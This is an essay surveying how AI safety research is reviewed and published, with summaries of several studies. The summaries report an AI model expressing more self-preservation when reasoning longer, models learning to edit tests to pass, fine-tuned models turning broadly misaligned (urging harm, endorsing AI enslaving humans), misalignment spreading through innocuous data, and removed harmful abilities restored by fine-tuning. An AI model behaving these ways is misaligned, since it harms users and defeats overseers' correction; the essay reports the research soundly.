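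*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Casper and 31 colleagues, collects problems with RLHF, reviews ways to reduce them, and proposes standards for auditing AI systems and disclosing how developers trained them. According to its announcement on LessWrong, it covers more than 250 papers. To fit the nine pages that NeurIPS allows, it would have had to cover about 28 papers a page. TMLR published the survey in 2023, the same year it was first posted, whereas the alignment survey in *ACM Computing Surveys* took two years.

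Developers have since added training that doesn't rely on human judges for some tasks. A computer can check whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct, and reward the model accordingly. This makes the survey's description of human feedback as *the* central method out of date. But a computer can't easily check whether medical advice is kind or an essay is fair, and a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to edit the tests.

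*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), sets out 18 challenges. Seven concern scientific understanding of language models, six concern methods for developing and deploying them, and five concern their place in society. The version posted in April 2024 has about 100 pages of main text and lists more than 200 research questions, each meant to be roughly the size of a dissertation project. Anwar and colleagues wrote it mainly to help junior researchers and newcomers find something to work on.

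"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" defines a system as aligned if it is trying to do what its developer intends, even if it fails for lack of ability. It defines a system as safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm, which leaves out deliberate harm. A philosophy referee would probably notice that malicious use, one of the paper's 18 challenges, fits these definitions only if a model that helps a criminal counts as misaligned because its developer didn't intend that.

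Some of the questions quickly became dated. A few months after Anwar and colleagues asked whether scaling improves a model's reasoning, companies began selling models that reason at length before answering. They also wrote about AI agents largely as a risk to understand in advance, but many companies now use agents for everyday work.

The other two surveys each cover a narrower field. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, deal with the technical analysis and tools needed to govern AI. If a law made developers report any training run above a certain size, for example, someone would have to work out whether size is a good guide to danger, whether the rule would catch the dangerous runs, and how an inspector could tell that a company had hidden one. The paper covers all three kinds of work: finding where intervention is needed, judging whether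 a measure would be effective, and designing ways to enforce it. The details of the rules have changed since the preprint was posted in July 2024, and the European Union has since issued its code of practice for general-purpose AI, but regulators still need to check compliance.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) do the same for research on how neural networks produce their answers. They argue that the methods need conceptual and practical improvement, that researchers must work out how to apply them to particular goals, and that the field has to deal with social as well as technical problems. *Causal Abstraction*, the JMLR paper on what claims about a network's workings mean, is one attempt at conceptual improvement.

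### Who can review a hundred pages?

TMLR gives reviewers four weeks for any long paper, whether it has 13 pages or 100. A reviewer who spent three full working days on the main text by Anwar and colleagues would have about 14 minutes a page, including any time spent checking cited papers. TMLR warns in its *Guidelines for authors* that unusually long submissions are likely to take longer to review.

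Finding reviewers is even harder. More than 100 people wrote the four surveys, and Stephen Casper worked on all four. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists roughly 30 authors from 18 organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An editor who wanted reviewers without close ties to the authors would have had to look beyond many of the groups that knew the subject best. Good machine learning researchers would still be available, but they would be less likely to know which important problem the survey had left out.

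Forum readers can point out missing citations. When Casper and colleagues announced their survey on LessWrong, one reader said it lacked several key citations and listed some, including the reader's own work. The reader received thanks and a promise to consider adding them. The exchange took little effort, but people who notice a missing paper are often the ones who wrote it. A reviewer with no stake in the citations could say whether the missing work would change the survey's conclusions.

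### Experiments with unwelcome results

TMLR does not require papers to beat earlier results, so it suits experiments that find something working badly. An early example is *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023), which studied tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Such tasks matter because developers usually expect a larger model to be better and use trends in smaller models to predict what the next model will do.

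Some of the trends reversed. For instance, accuracy might fall from 60% to 45% as models grew, then rise to 80% in the largest. Someone who saw only the fall would have expected the largest model to do worst. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that such trends are a less reliable guide to larger models than people had thought. This also makes it harder to predict a dangerous ability from smaller models.

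Two years later, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about models that can reason for longer before answering. They built four kinds of tasks: counting with irrelevant details, predicting numbers from data with misleading features, logic puzzles with many constraints, and questions about the risks of advanced AI. In one counting task, the prompt tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits it has. The correct answer is two, but the irrelevant percentage could lead the model to do an unnecessary calculation.

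On these tasks, models did worse when they reasoned longer. Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant information, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but relied too much on how a problem was framed, for instance on its resemblance to a familiar puzzle. All the models had trouble staying focused on complex deductions. These models are now more than a year old, so the results don't describe the latest ones. The advice to test a model at several reasoning lengths still applies, because a safety test that cuts reasoning short may miss what the model does when it reasons for longer.

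The most striking result for alignment is that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned longer. Bostrom predicted in 2012 that many intelligent agents would try to preserve themselves, but a model can express a preference against being switched off without acting on it. Gema and colleagues wrote only that longer reasoning "may amplify concerning behaviors" and that the model showed more "expressions" of self-preservation, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

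Another TMLR paper tested ways of removing harmful abilities from language models, including the machine unlearning methods surveyed earlier in *ACM Computing Surveys*. The researchers tried to restore the abilities with 11 attacks, five that changed only the model's input and six that altered the model itself. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small amount of data, undid the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. A model that seems to have lost a harmful ability may therefore still have it.

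The researchers also found that the success of tampering could predict how well new prompt attacks would work and give a cautious estimate of it. This is useful because nobody can try every possible prompt. If an evaluator tampers with a model and still recovers little of the harmful ability, prompts probably won't recover much either. Tampering requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so outsiders can't do it with most commercial models. The researchers showed the link between tampering and prompt attacks only for the attacks they tried, so it might not hold for a cleverer prompt.

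Anyone can download an open-weight model, so everyone has that access, including people who want to restore the harmful ability. A March 2026 paper in TMLR lists 16 open technical challenges for making such models safer and notes that people can modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. The paper covers a similar subject to the tampering experiment but consists mostly of questions.

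TMLR requires authors to include a broader impact statement if their work carries a significant risk of harm, describing the possible harm and discussing how to reduce it. That makes them think about misuse, but it doesn't warn developers. ACL's rule that authors must contact the developers before submitting is better for newly discovered attacks on a company's model. It would do little for open-weight models, since a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

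### Does longer reasoning cause the mistakes?

TMLR's main test is whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, and a LessWrong reader raised an objection of this kind to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Gema and colleagues gave the models reasoning budgets, but answers still varied in length within a single budget. The reader suggested that a confused model may both reason longer and answer wrongly, in which case confusion, not length, would be causing the mistakes. The reader acknowledged that Gema and colleagues had controlled for the difficulty of each question, but said they had not controlled for whether the model got stuck on a particular attempt.

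This could be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. A model answers 100 questions under the same budget. It handles 80 without confusion, using about 1,000 words of reasoning on each, and gets 95% of them right. It gets confused by the other 20, uses about 4,000 words on each, and gets 40% right. The long answers are far less accurate than the short ones, but forcing the model to stop after 1,000 words might not correct any mistakes.

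A better test is to ask the same 100 questions under a small reasoning budget and again under a large one, so that both runs contain the same potentially confusing questions. If the extra reasoning does no harm, the model should get about 84% right in both runs (76 of the first 80 questions and 8 of the other 20). If accuracy drops to 70% under the large budget, the larger budget is the most likely cause, even if it lowers accuracy by giving the model more chances to get confused.

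Gema and colleagues set budgets of different sizes, so the objection has much less force against comparisons between those budgets than against results grouped by answer length. Under TMLR's criteria, a reviewer who raised it could ask them either to rely on the comparison between budgets or to narrow the claim to say that longer answers are more often wrong. The narrower claim would be much less useful to a developer. If longer reasoning causes mistakes, the developer can limit it, but if confusion causes both the longer reasoning and the mistakes, the developer has to find out what is confusing the model.

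The abstract's main claim stayed the same. The July 2025 version, written before TMLR published the paper that December, and the version in ICLR's 2026 listing both say that "extending the reasoning length" of these models "deteriorates performance". If the comparisons between budgets are sound, this wording didn't need to change. But a reader who sees only the abstract can't tell that the claim depends on which comparison the researchers made.

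### Agendas and forecasts

TMLR's main test is harder to apply to surveys of open problems. A reviewer can check whether Anwar and colleagues describe earlier research correctly and whether someone has already answered one of their questions. It is much harder to check their claim that each of the 18 challenges is "foundational", meaning that assuring the safety of language models would be very difficult without overcoming it. Nobody has yet assured a language model's safety, so reviewers have no successful case to compare with.

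Anwar and colleagues prioritized challenges they considered unambiguous over speculative ones, which made the reviewers' job easier. This focus is reasonable in a guide for new researchers. But authors who expect reviewers to demand evidence have a reason to leave out problems that don't exist yet, such as how to control a system far more capable than its operators. Those problems motivated much of the early work on alignment, and the philosophy journals are usually a better place for them.

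Surveys with many authors can also make it hard to tell how many of them hold a given view. The survey by Sharkey and colleagues synthesizes the views of its 30 authors. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, prepared it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. According to its LessWrong announcement, the perspectives in it don't necessarily reflect those of any individual author. The evidence that a particular problem deserves priority may be that several experts thought so. That is useful, but the survey would be more informative if it also said how many of the 30 disagreed.

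Its abstract also includes a forecast that progress in interpretability "promises to provide greater assurance over AI system behavior". This wording is the same in the January 2025 version and the one TMLR published in September. Most readers will take it as a hope, not a finding. If a funder or regulator relied on it, the forecast would matter more, and a reviewer could usefully ask what result would show that the hope had failed.

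TMLR treats the final version of an accepted paper as fixed and allows later changes only in exceptional cases. This does little harm to the experiment on unlearning, because it will remain true that those methods failed within 16 steps, but a list of open problems starts to go out of date as soon as researchers solve one. Authors can revise their preprint instead, but then the version most worth reading is one that TMLR has not reviewed.

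TMLR gives critics a better route than most conferences do. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track for refutations and critiques, argues that machine learning conferences have no official way to criticize flawed papers and correct the record. As a result, criticism often ends up in informal channels where nobody evaluates it rigorously. At TMLR, the LessWrong reader could repeat the reasoning experiment, separate the effects of confusion and length, and submit the results as a paper, even if they only confirmed what Gema and colleagues had found. This would take far more work than writing a comment, though, and the reader would wait about three months for a decision.

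## Safety findings in Nature, Science and other general journals, 2023–2026

*Nature* and *Science* publish work from every science, and their editors want papers that will interest readers outside the paper's own field. Unlike TMLR, *Nature* asks its referees to comment on a paper's "originality and significance". The detector paper would have to explain why a biologist should read it.

These journals publish both research papers and policy articles on AI safety, and acceptance means something different for each. A research paper reports evidence, so referees can say what is missing and ask for more. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which *Science* published in 2024, is a policy article, closer to Bostrom's papers in *Global Policy* than to an experiment. An editor can check the facts and logic of such an article, but no test can settle whether its advice is good. It is therefore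 a mistake to cite a policy article as though *Science* had confirmed its conclusions.

### Invented answers and recycled data

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2024) presents a method for catching some of the false answers that language models invent. It focuses on confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model may correctly name the protein that the drug sotorasib targets on one attempt and name a similar but wrong protein on the next.

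Their method asks the model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simpler of their two versions, the method then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. If six name one protein and four name another, $H$ is about 0.67. A method that compared exact wording could treat ten differently phrased but correct answers as ten different answers and score them 2.30, wrongly indicating that the model was highly uncertain.

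Farquhar and colleagues tested this method on five sets of questions and six models. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best of the three rival methods gave about 70%.

The method can't detect consistently wrong answers. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it ten times and score 0, as will a model that reliably gives a false answer because training rewarded it. Farquhar and colleagues exclude both cases. The method is therefore more useful for finding unreliable answers than for finding deceptive ones, which worry alignment researchers more.

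A month later, *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), a study of what happens when each generation of models learns from the output of the last. One way information can disappear is by chance. Suppose one in 1,000 documents mentions a rare disease, and a model that reproduces this rate perfectly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If so, the successor can't learn about it, and neither can any later model trained only on the successor's output.

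Eight months after their paper appeared in *Nature*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) published an *Author Correction* to fix a sentence in the theoretical section that wrongly stated which quantities they had set to zero. The journal's reviewers had missed the error.

### Training on bad code

For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw, but none of the data mentioned security. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm.

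The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. It suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of model for comparison: one on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code but with user messages that asked for it, for instance for teaching. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical. It suggests that the original model picked up something about an assistant that secretly gives people bad code, and carried it over to other conversations.

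The effect also appeared when the researchers trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences from a model they had instructed to be evil. The training data left out that instruction, but the sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. A base model, which has not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant, became misaligned too, so the effect doesn't depend on a quirk of developers' safety training.

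### Traits that pass through numbers

Betley then worked with researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere on a related experiment, which *Nature* published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues). The researchers told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number or punctuation, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named owls as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward.

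Misalignment could spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, then removed 34 numbers with strong associations, including 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining output gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. The rate was about 8% when the student was trained on the teacher's written reasoning on school mathematics problems, even after the researchers had removed every wrong answer and every sign of misalignment.

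The student generally acquired the trait only if it and the teacher had started as the same model. The only different models that could pass traits to each other were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point. This makes it unlikely that the numbers contained a coded message about owls, because any capable model could have picked up such a message.

Cloud and colleagues also prove that something like this should happen in neural networks generally. A simplified version of the reasoning shows why. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher changes its weights by a small step $\Delta_T$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how a small change in the weights affects the network's outputs on some set of inputs, so the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student now takes one step toward copying those outputs, and training minimizes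 the squared difference, its own change is $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. Then

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never goes against the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about, and except in a rare borderline case it goes partly in the same direction. If the teacher's step increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will tend to increase the student's preference for them too.

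The theorem covers only one small training step from a shared starting point, so it can't predict how strong the effect will be after full training. In the experiments with open-weight models, preferences for some animals didn't transfer, and Cloud and colleagues don't know why. But the result matters to a company that trains a new model on output from an earlier version. If the earlier version was misaligned, reading the data may not reveal the problem, so the company also needs to know which model produced the data.

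### What *Nature*'s referees wanted

*Nature* now publishes the referees' reports and authors' replies with every accepted research paper submitted after June 16, 2025. The publisher announced the change in *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025). According to The Scientist's *Transparent Peer Review*, *Nature Communications* made this optional in 2016 and mandatory in 2022, and *Nature* made it optional in 2020. Referees stay anonymous unless they choose to be named, according to InPublishing. Reports on rejected papers remain private, so outsiders can't compare the safety papers *Nature* accepted with those it rejected.

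Betley and colleagues submitted their paper on April 18, 2025, before the new rule, so they must have chosen to publish the reports. The *Peer Review File* contains two sets of comments on each of two versions. (A third referee had helped write one of them.)

Referee 1, who clearly knew the alignment literature, pointed out that most arguments about dangerous AI, such as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, involve systems that harm people as a means to something else. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers seemed to treat human suffering as good in itself, and the referee wanted Betley and colleagues to discuss this. They replied that they weren't confident enough to say what the models' goals were, or whether the models had any. They added a discussion of evidence that the training strengthens a "toxic persona" inside the model, and Referee 1 recommended acceptance.

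Referee 2 called the observations "original, but of questionable significance" and asked for much more. The main requests from the two referees had mixed results:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Organize the results around the explanations they test (Referee 1) | Betley and colleagues restructured the paper |
| Try less random settings of the model (Referee 2) | New experiment; misalignment still appeared |
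| Add comparisons for the number sequences (Referee 2) | Two new comparisons; almost no misalignment |
| Test training data on other subjects (Referee 2) | The editor let them cite other papers |
| Test defenses (Referee 2) | A discussion of other researchers' results |
| Stop calling the effect "emergent" (Referee 2) | They kept the word and added a defense of it |

The sharpest argument was over the word "emergent". Referee 2 thought it misused a term from the study of complex systems and urged Betley and colleagues not to make *Nature* "complicit in this confusion". They first replied that later papers already used the name, which is a weak reason to keep a misleading one. Their second reply was better. Since 2022, machine learning researchers had called an ability emergent if it appeared in larger models but not in smaller ones, and this kind of misalignment was almost absent in weaker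 models. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* sets out this defense at length. Readers from other sciences might still misunderstand the word, which was the referee's concern.

Referee 2's main scientific objection was that the finding shouldn't surprise anyone. Earlier research had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so training on insecure code might simply weaken refusal in general. Betley and colleagues answered that refusal concerns how a model responds to harmful requests, whereas their model gave harmful answers to innocent questions. They had already trained models to stop refusing, and those models behaved differently from the one trained on insecure code.

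That answer is convincing, because a loss of refusals alone would not explain why a model directs a bored user to the medicine cabinet. The objection still improved the paper. Betley and colleagues had only cited the refusal research as related work, but in the published version they discuss it as a possible parallel, since a single internal feature might also drive many kinds of misalignment.

Referee 2 had a stronger case on whether the effect went beyond code and numbers. When other researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, they got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues cited these results instead of running their own tests. Referee 2 objected that the follow-up work had not been peer reviewed and that its results weren't in the paper. Two of the follow-up papers also shared authors with the *Nature* paper.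 Others came from separate groups, including one at OpenAI, so the finding doesn't depend on a single team. But the *Nature* paper, which was peer reviewed, relied partly on preprints for a central claim.

Referee 2 still had "substantial reservations" after the first revision. Betley and colleagues rewrote the paper again, and the editor accepted it without a third round of reports. Editors may overrule a referee, and this decision seems defensible. Readers who doubt the paper can read the strongest case against it and the replies.

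General journals can in principle bring in referees from several disciplines. *Science*'s large experiment on persuasion by AI, for example, needed referees who understood both opinion research and language models. The *Peer Review File* shows little sign of such a mix, as both referees wrote like machine learning researchers.

### DeepSeek-R1 goes through review

In September 2025 *Nature* published a paper on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reasons at length before answering. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reprinted from *Nature*'s news pages, describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. The paper is mainly about improving a model's mathematics and coding, but the peer review also covered several questions relevant to safety.

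In response to the referees, DeepSeek's researchers toned down language that made R1 sound human. They also added details about its safety and the kinds of data they had used. The supplement disclosed for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it was built on.

The referees also asked about a suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from the web, which contains plenty of AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told *Nature*'s reporter that he couldn't be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method showed that DeepSeek probably hadn't needed OpenAI's examples.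 Those attempts are sensible evidence that DeepSeek could have done without the examples, but showing that it did would require the training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

Another referee, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, doubts that the text R1 writes before an answer shows how it reached the answer, a question the review left unsettled, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. During training, the model made several attempts at each problem and received a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, so a correct attempt received the full reward even if it included pointless detours. DeepSeek's researchers noted that phrases like "wait" became more common during training and took this as a sign of reflection, but Kambhampati thinks people read too much into such phrases. If he is right, users may be mistaken to trust an answer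 because the reasoning looks careful.

He also pointed out that the method needs a good model to start from. If a model makes 15 attempts at a problem and each has a 10% chance of being right, it has a 79% chance of producing at least one correct answer to learn from. If each attempt has a 1% chance, that falls to 14%. Some of R1's ability therefore came from the earlier model, whose training data *Nature*'s readers still can't inspect.

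After publication, a critic raised similar points in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and explained them in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The critic welcomed DeepSeek's decision to submit to review but objected to the lack of information about the training data, the difficulty of reproducing the work and the limits of the safety tests, which used fixed prompts while real attackers keep trying new ones. The paper also didn't discuss who would be responsible if the model produced something harmful.

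DeepSeek's researchers answered the question about OpenAI's output because the referees asked it before *Nature* accepted the paper. A critic writing in another journal doesn't have that leverage. But DeepSeek had released R1 in January, before the review, and people had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September, so correcting the paper would have done little about any safety danger the referees found.

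### Old models and short papers

*Nature* took seven months to accept Betley and colleagues' paper and nearly two more to publish it, on January 14, 2026, much longer than NeurIPS takes. Other researchers could read the preprint from February 2025, and Willison (2025) quoted its summary on his blog on February 25. ICML published an earlier version later that year. The *Nature* paper presents the original finding as previous work and adds further experiments.

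Because of the delay, some details in the papers were out of date by publication. Betley and colleagues refer to "the most recent GPT-4.1", although OpenAI had released newer models by the time the paper appeared. Farquhar and colleagues had developed a version of their method for GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't let users see the model's output probabilities. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI had made them available by publication.

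The age of the models does little to weaken Betley and colleagues' main point, that the effect exists. But a rate measured on GPT-4o is little help to a company that wants to know how often its own model would misbehave. The wait also helped by giving other researchers time to try the experiment on different models and subjects. Without their results, Betley and colleagues would have had a much weaker answer to Referee 2.

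A short format can make a paper less informative than its peer review file. Betley and colleagues twice cited *Nature*'s space limits as a reason for leaving out analysis that Referee 2 wanted. Referee 2 also asked whether the effect would occur if only a small part of the training data was bad, as is likely in practice. In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues cite follow-up research in which bad examples had to make up 75% of the data for insecure code, but only 25% for medical advice. The published paper mentions only the 75% figure, so a hospital that wanted to fine-tune a model could easily underestimate the risk.

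*Nature* also favors surprising results. Referee 1 considered this paper's surprising result a reason to publish it, while Referee 2 complained that its scientific value seemed to rest entirely on surprise. Betley and colleagues name GPT-4o and a model from Alibaba in their abstract, then report misaligned responses in "as many as 50% of cases". That rate comes from GPT-4.1, which the abstract doesn't name, and the rate for GPT-4o was 20%. A team that trained a model on insecure code and found no wider effect would probably have a better chance of publishing in TMLR.

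A *Nature* paper reaches people who would never read TMLR. When Betley and colleagues' paper came out, Science Media Centre Spain published comments from the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll, who said that narrow training had caused surprisingly broad misalignment "in some cases". Springer Nature's press release said that models "may" carry bad behavior over to unrelated tasks. But the headline on Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, which included the release, said that an AI trained to write bad code "will become bad at unrelated tasks too". Betley and colleagues had found that most of GPT-4o's answers were still harmless and that the models' general abilities had not noticeably declined.

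## What journal papers count for in safety researchers' careers

A paper in *Nature* would look good on almost anyone's CV. An ordinary journal article might get a philosopher a job but make almost no difference to the career of an engineer at an AI company. Safety researchers come from both backgrounds and several others, so two people working on the same problem may have very different reasons to submit to a journal.

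### Who needs journal articles

Machine learning academics mostly need conference papers. *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer science in Hungary, reports that ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, considers top conference papers when it evaluates people and has no formal criterion for journals. At the Technion in Israel, doctoral students need a first-author paper at a top-ranked conference before defending their thesis. As described, that rule would count the detector paper for its first author if NeurIPS accepted it, but not if TMLR did.

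Philosophers and economists depend on journals much more. In economics, a handful of general journals carry special weight in tenure decisions, and few of their editors specialize in AI. American law professors publish mainly in law reviews, most of which students edit. An article about liability for an AI system's mistakes can therefore help its author get tenure even if no other legal scholar refereed it.

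Political scientists need articles and books. British universities submit selected work to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment that helps determine their research funding. *Cultivating conformity or promoting pluralism?* (Farrand Carrapico and Wolff, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the 2021 submissions in politics and international studies were journal articles and about a fifth were books. Of more than 4,000 submissions, only nine were working papers and six were research reports for outside bodies.

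People who study AI governance often write reports for governments or nonprofits. If a report changes a law, the university may be able to submit it as evidence of impact, and a top-rated impact case is worth more than a top-rated article. But Farrand Carrapico and Wolff say that promotion and grant criteria in the field still center on articles and books, so the university may benefit more from the report than the researcher who wrote it.

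Companies and nonprofits can hire on whatever evidence they find convincing. In 2021, the big alignment institutions weren't pushing their researchers to publish, according to the forum post that proposed an alignment journal. Company researchers have since published in TMLR and *Nature*, perhaps because they want to reach other scientists or might later apply for a university job.

### Getting TMLR into the databases

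Some universities count an article only if its journal appears in a database such as Scopus or Web of Science. This causes trouble for authors who publish in new journals, however good the reviewing is. Cho and colleagues, writing as TMLR's editors, reported that several authors had asked them to get the journal indexed in both databases. The editors recalled that institutions with this rule included universities in South America and Europe, but did not name any.

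TMLR's editors applied for indexing in mid-2024. Scopus approved the journal on January 14, 2025, nearly three years after it opened, and the Directory of Open Access Journals, a catalog of free journals, approved it the next day. The editors were still waiting for a decision from Web of Science. TMLR's news page lists no such decision through January 2026, but it never listed the Scopus approval either, so an author who needs a Web of Science listing would need to check the database.

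Web of Science matters partly because inclusion leads to an impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. *ACM TORS enters Web of Science*, a blog post about a young journal on recommender systems, says many evaluators first check whether a journal has an impact factor, so a low one is often better than none. Web of Science had just accepted the journal, but the post gives 2027 as the earliest year for its first impact factor and 2028 as more likely. A PhD student who must publish in a journal with an impact factor to graduate may not be able to wait that long.

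The post also distinguishes indexing from scientific quality. Web of Science checks, among other things, whether a journal publishes regularly and describes its editorial process openly. These checks can help a university exclude fake journals, but they can't establish whether a particular alignment paper is sound.

### Countries that rank journals and conferences

Indexing also affects national rankings. Hungarian evaluators use the SCImago journal ranking, which relies on Scopus data, so a Hungarian researcher's TMLR paper would have had no rank before 2025. A conference paper might not have counted for much either. Tapolcai and colleagues knew of only three Hungarian doctoral schools whose rules explicitly recognized high-quality conference papers.

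Some Hungarian computer scientists therefore turn conference papers into journal articles purely to get credit at home. Tapolcai and colleagues call this "double bookkeeping", but their data suggest that most conference papers never become journal articles. Of 316 papers at top-ranked conferences, 45 also appeared in a journal under the same title and 248 did not. The true number of journal versions is probably higher, because the search missed any with new titles.

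One proposal would use the CORE ranking, an Australasian list that grades conferences from A* down to C, to compare conference papers with journal articles. A paper at an A* conference would count as much as an article in one of the top 10% of journals, and a paper at an A conference as much as an article in the rest of the top quarter. About 6% of conference papers appear at A* conferences and another 11% at A conferences.

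The comparison depends partly on how selective the conferences are. Tapolcai and colleagues say A* conferences accept 10% to 20% of submissions, but NeurIPS and CVPR, which they include in that group, recently accepted about 25%. The proposal would still be fairer to machine learning researchers than ignoring their best papers. But exactly how many journal articles a conference paper should count for is a convention, since nobody has shown that a NeurIPS paper is as good as an article in a top journal.

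They also calculate a conference score for each researcher. An A* paper is worth 1 point, an A paper 1/3, and a paper at an unranked conference 1/15. So 15 papers at a small, unranked alignment conference would count as much as one at NeurIPS, even if the small conference's reviewers knew the subject much better. The weights are based largely on how rare each kind of paper is, which is a doubtful measure of the work or thought it took.

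Of the 56 Hungarian researchers with at least 12 points, 43 now work abroad, compared with 49 of the 228 with between one and three points. Hungary's preference for journals may have led some of the high scorers to leave. But they may also have moved before scoring highly, since researchers abroad may have had more money, better-connected colleagues and more reason to write conference papers.

Several Chinese universities go further and directly fund papers at highly ranked conferences. Tapolcai and colleagues write that Chinese researchers have become visibly more common at these conferences but remain rare at lower-ranked ones. Researchers seem to respond to such rankings, so leaving a specialist safety venue off them is risky.

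### Britain's research assessment

The REF relies on expert panels in 34 subject areas instead of a ranked list. The funding bodies behind REF 2029 (2025), the next assessment, tell panels not to treat any form of output as better than another. Conference papers, software, datasets and policy analyses are eligible.

The same principle applied in 2021, but over 80% of the 185,594 submissions across all subjects were still journal articles. Universities chose what to submit, and many considered articles safer. Yet 44% of digital artefacts received the top grade, compared with 34% of journal articles. Universities submitted only 540 digital artefacts and presumably picked ones they were confident about, so these figures don't mean that the average website would score higher than the average article. Former panel members told Farrand Carrapico and Wolff that they were unsure how to score some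 unusual outputs, which gives a university in financial trouble a reason to stay cautious.

Some of the new rules in REF 2029 make it easier to employ someone who rarely publishes in journals. A department must submit about 2.5 outputs for each full-time researcher, but individuals no longer have a minimum. A department of 20 would need about 50 outputs, and ten people could supply them all at the expected maximum of five each. The department could therefore submit enough outputs even if one colleague wrote only forum posts, although it would have to explain why it left out any important research.

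Another rule reduces the value of a job candidate's existing articles. A university can normally submit only work that people did or published while it employed them, except for books and other long projects published up to five years before the author arrived. The funding bodies want universities to hire people for their future work, though a hiring panel will still use old articles to guess what that work will be like.

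British universities also have little reason to encourage academics to publish the same work twice. If a NeurIPS paper and its journal version share most of their material, the panel counts that material only once. A university can't submit journal editing as research, so an academic who spends a year running a new safety journal gets no output credit for that work.

### Visas

Foreign researchers may also need publications to work in the United States. The federal regulation *8 CFR 204.5* lists evidence that people can use to apply for permanent residence on the basis of extraordinary ability. It includes having written scholarly articles "in professional or major trade publications or other major media". Other kinds of evidence include judging other people's work, making original contributions of major significance, and being the subject of articles in major media.

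None of these requires a journal. According to Bloomberg Law's *USCIS EB-1A Evidence Requirement Updates*, published presentations at nationally or internationally recognized conferences also count under the immigration service's policy manual. A NeurIPS paper should therefore help. A workshop talk with no published paper would be harder to use, and an applicant would have to persuade an immigration officer that a research forum was a professional publication.

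Publication alone does not prove that a contribution was of major significance. Applicants must also show sustained national or international acclaim, according to *Extraordinary Ability* (2025), a section of the USCIS manual. An author whose *Nature* paper attracted press coverage would have stronger evidence than someone with several articles that nobody had discussed.

Refereeing may help too, since it involves judging other people's work. This gives some foreign researchers a reason to review for a journal without pay. People seeking a temporary O-1 visa for extraordinary ability face a similar assessment. In January 2025, the immigration service added examples of evidence for people in critical and emerging technologies, according to *Updated Policy Manual Guidance on O-1 Nonimmigrants of Extraordinary Ability* (2025).

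### One philosopher, three outlets

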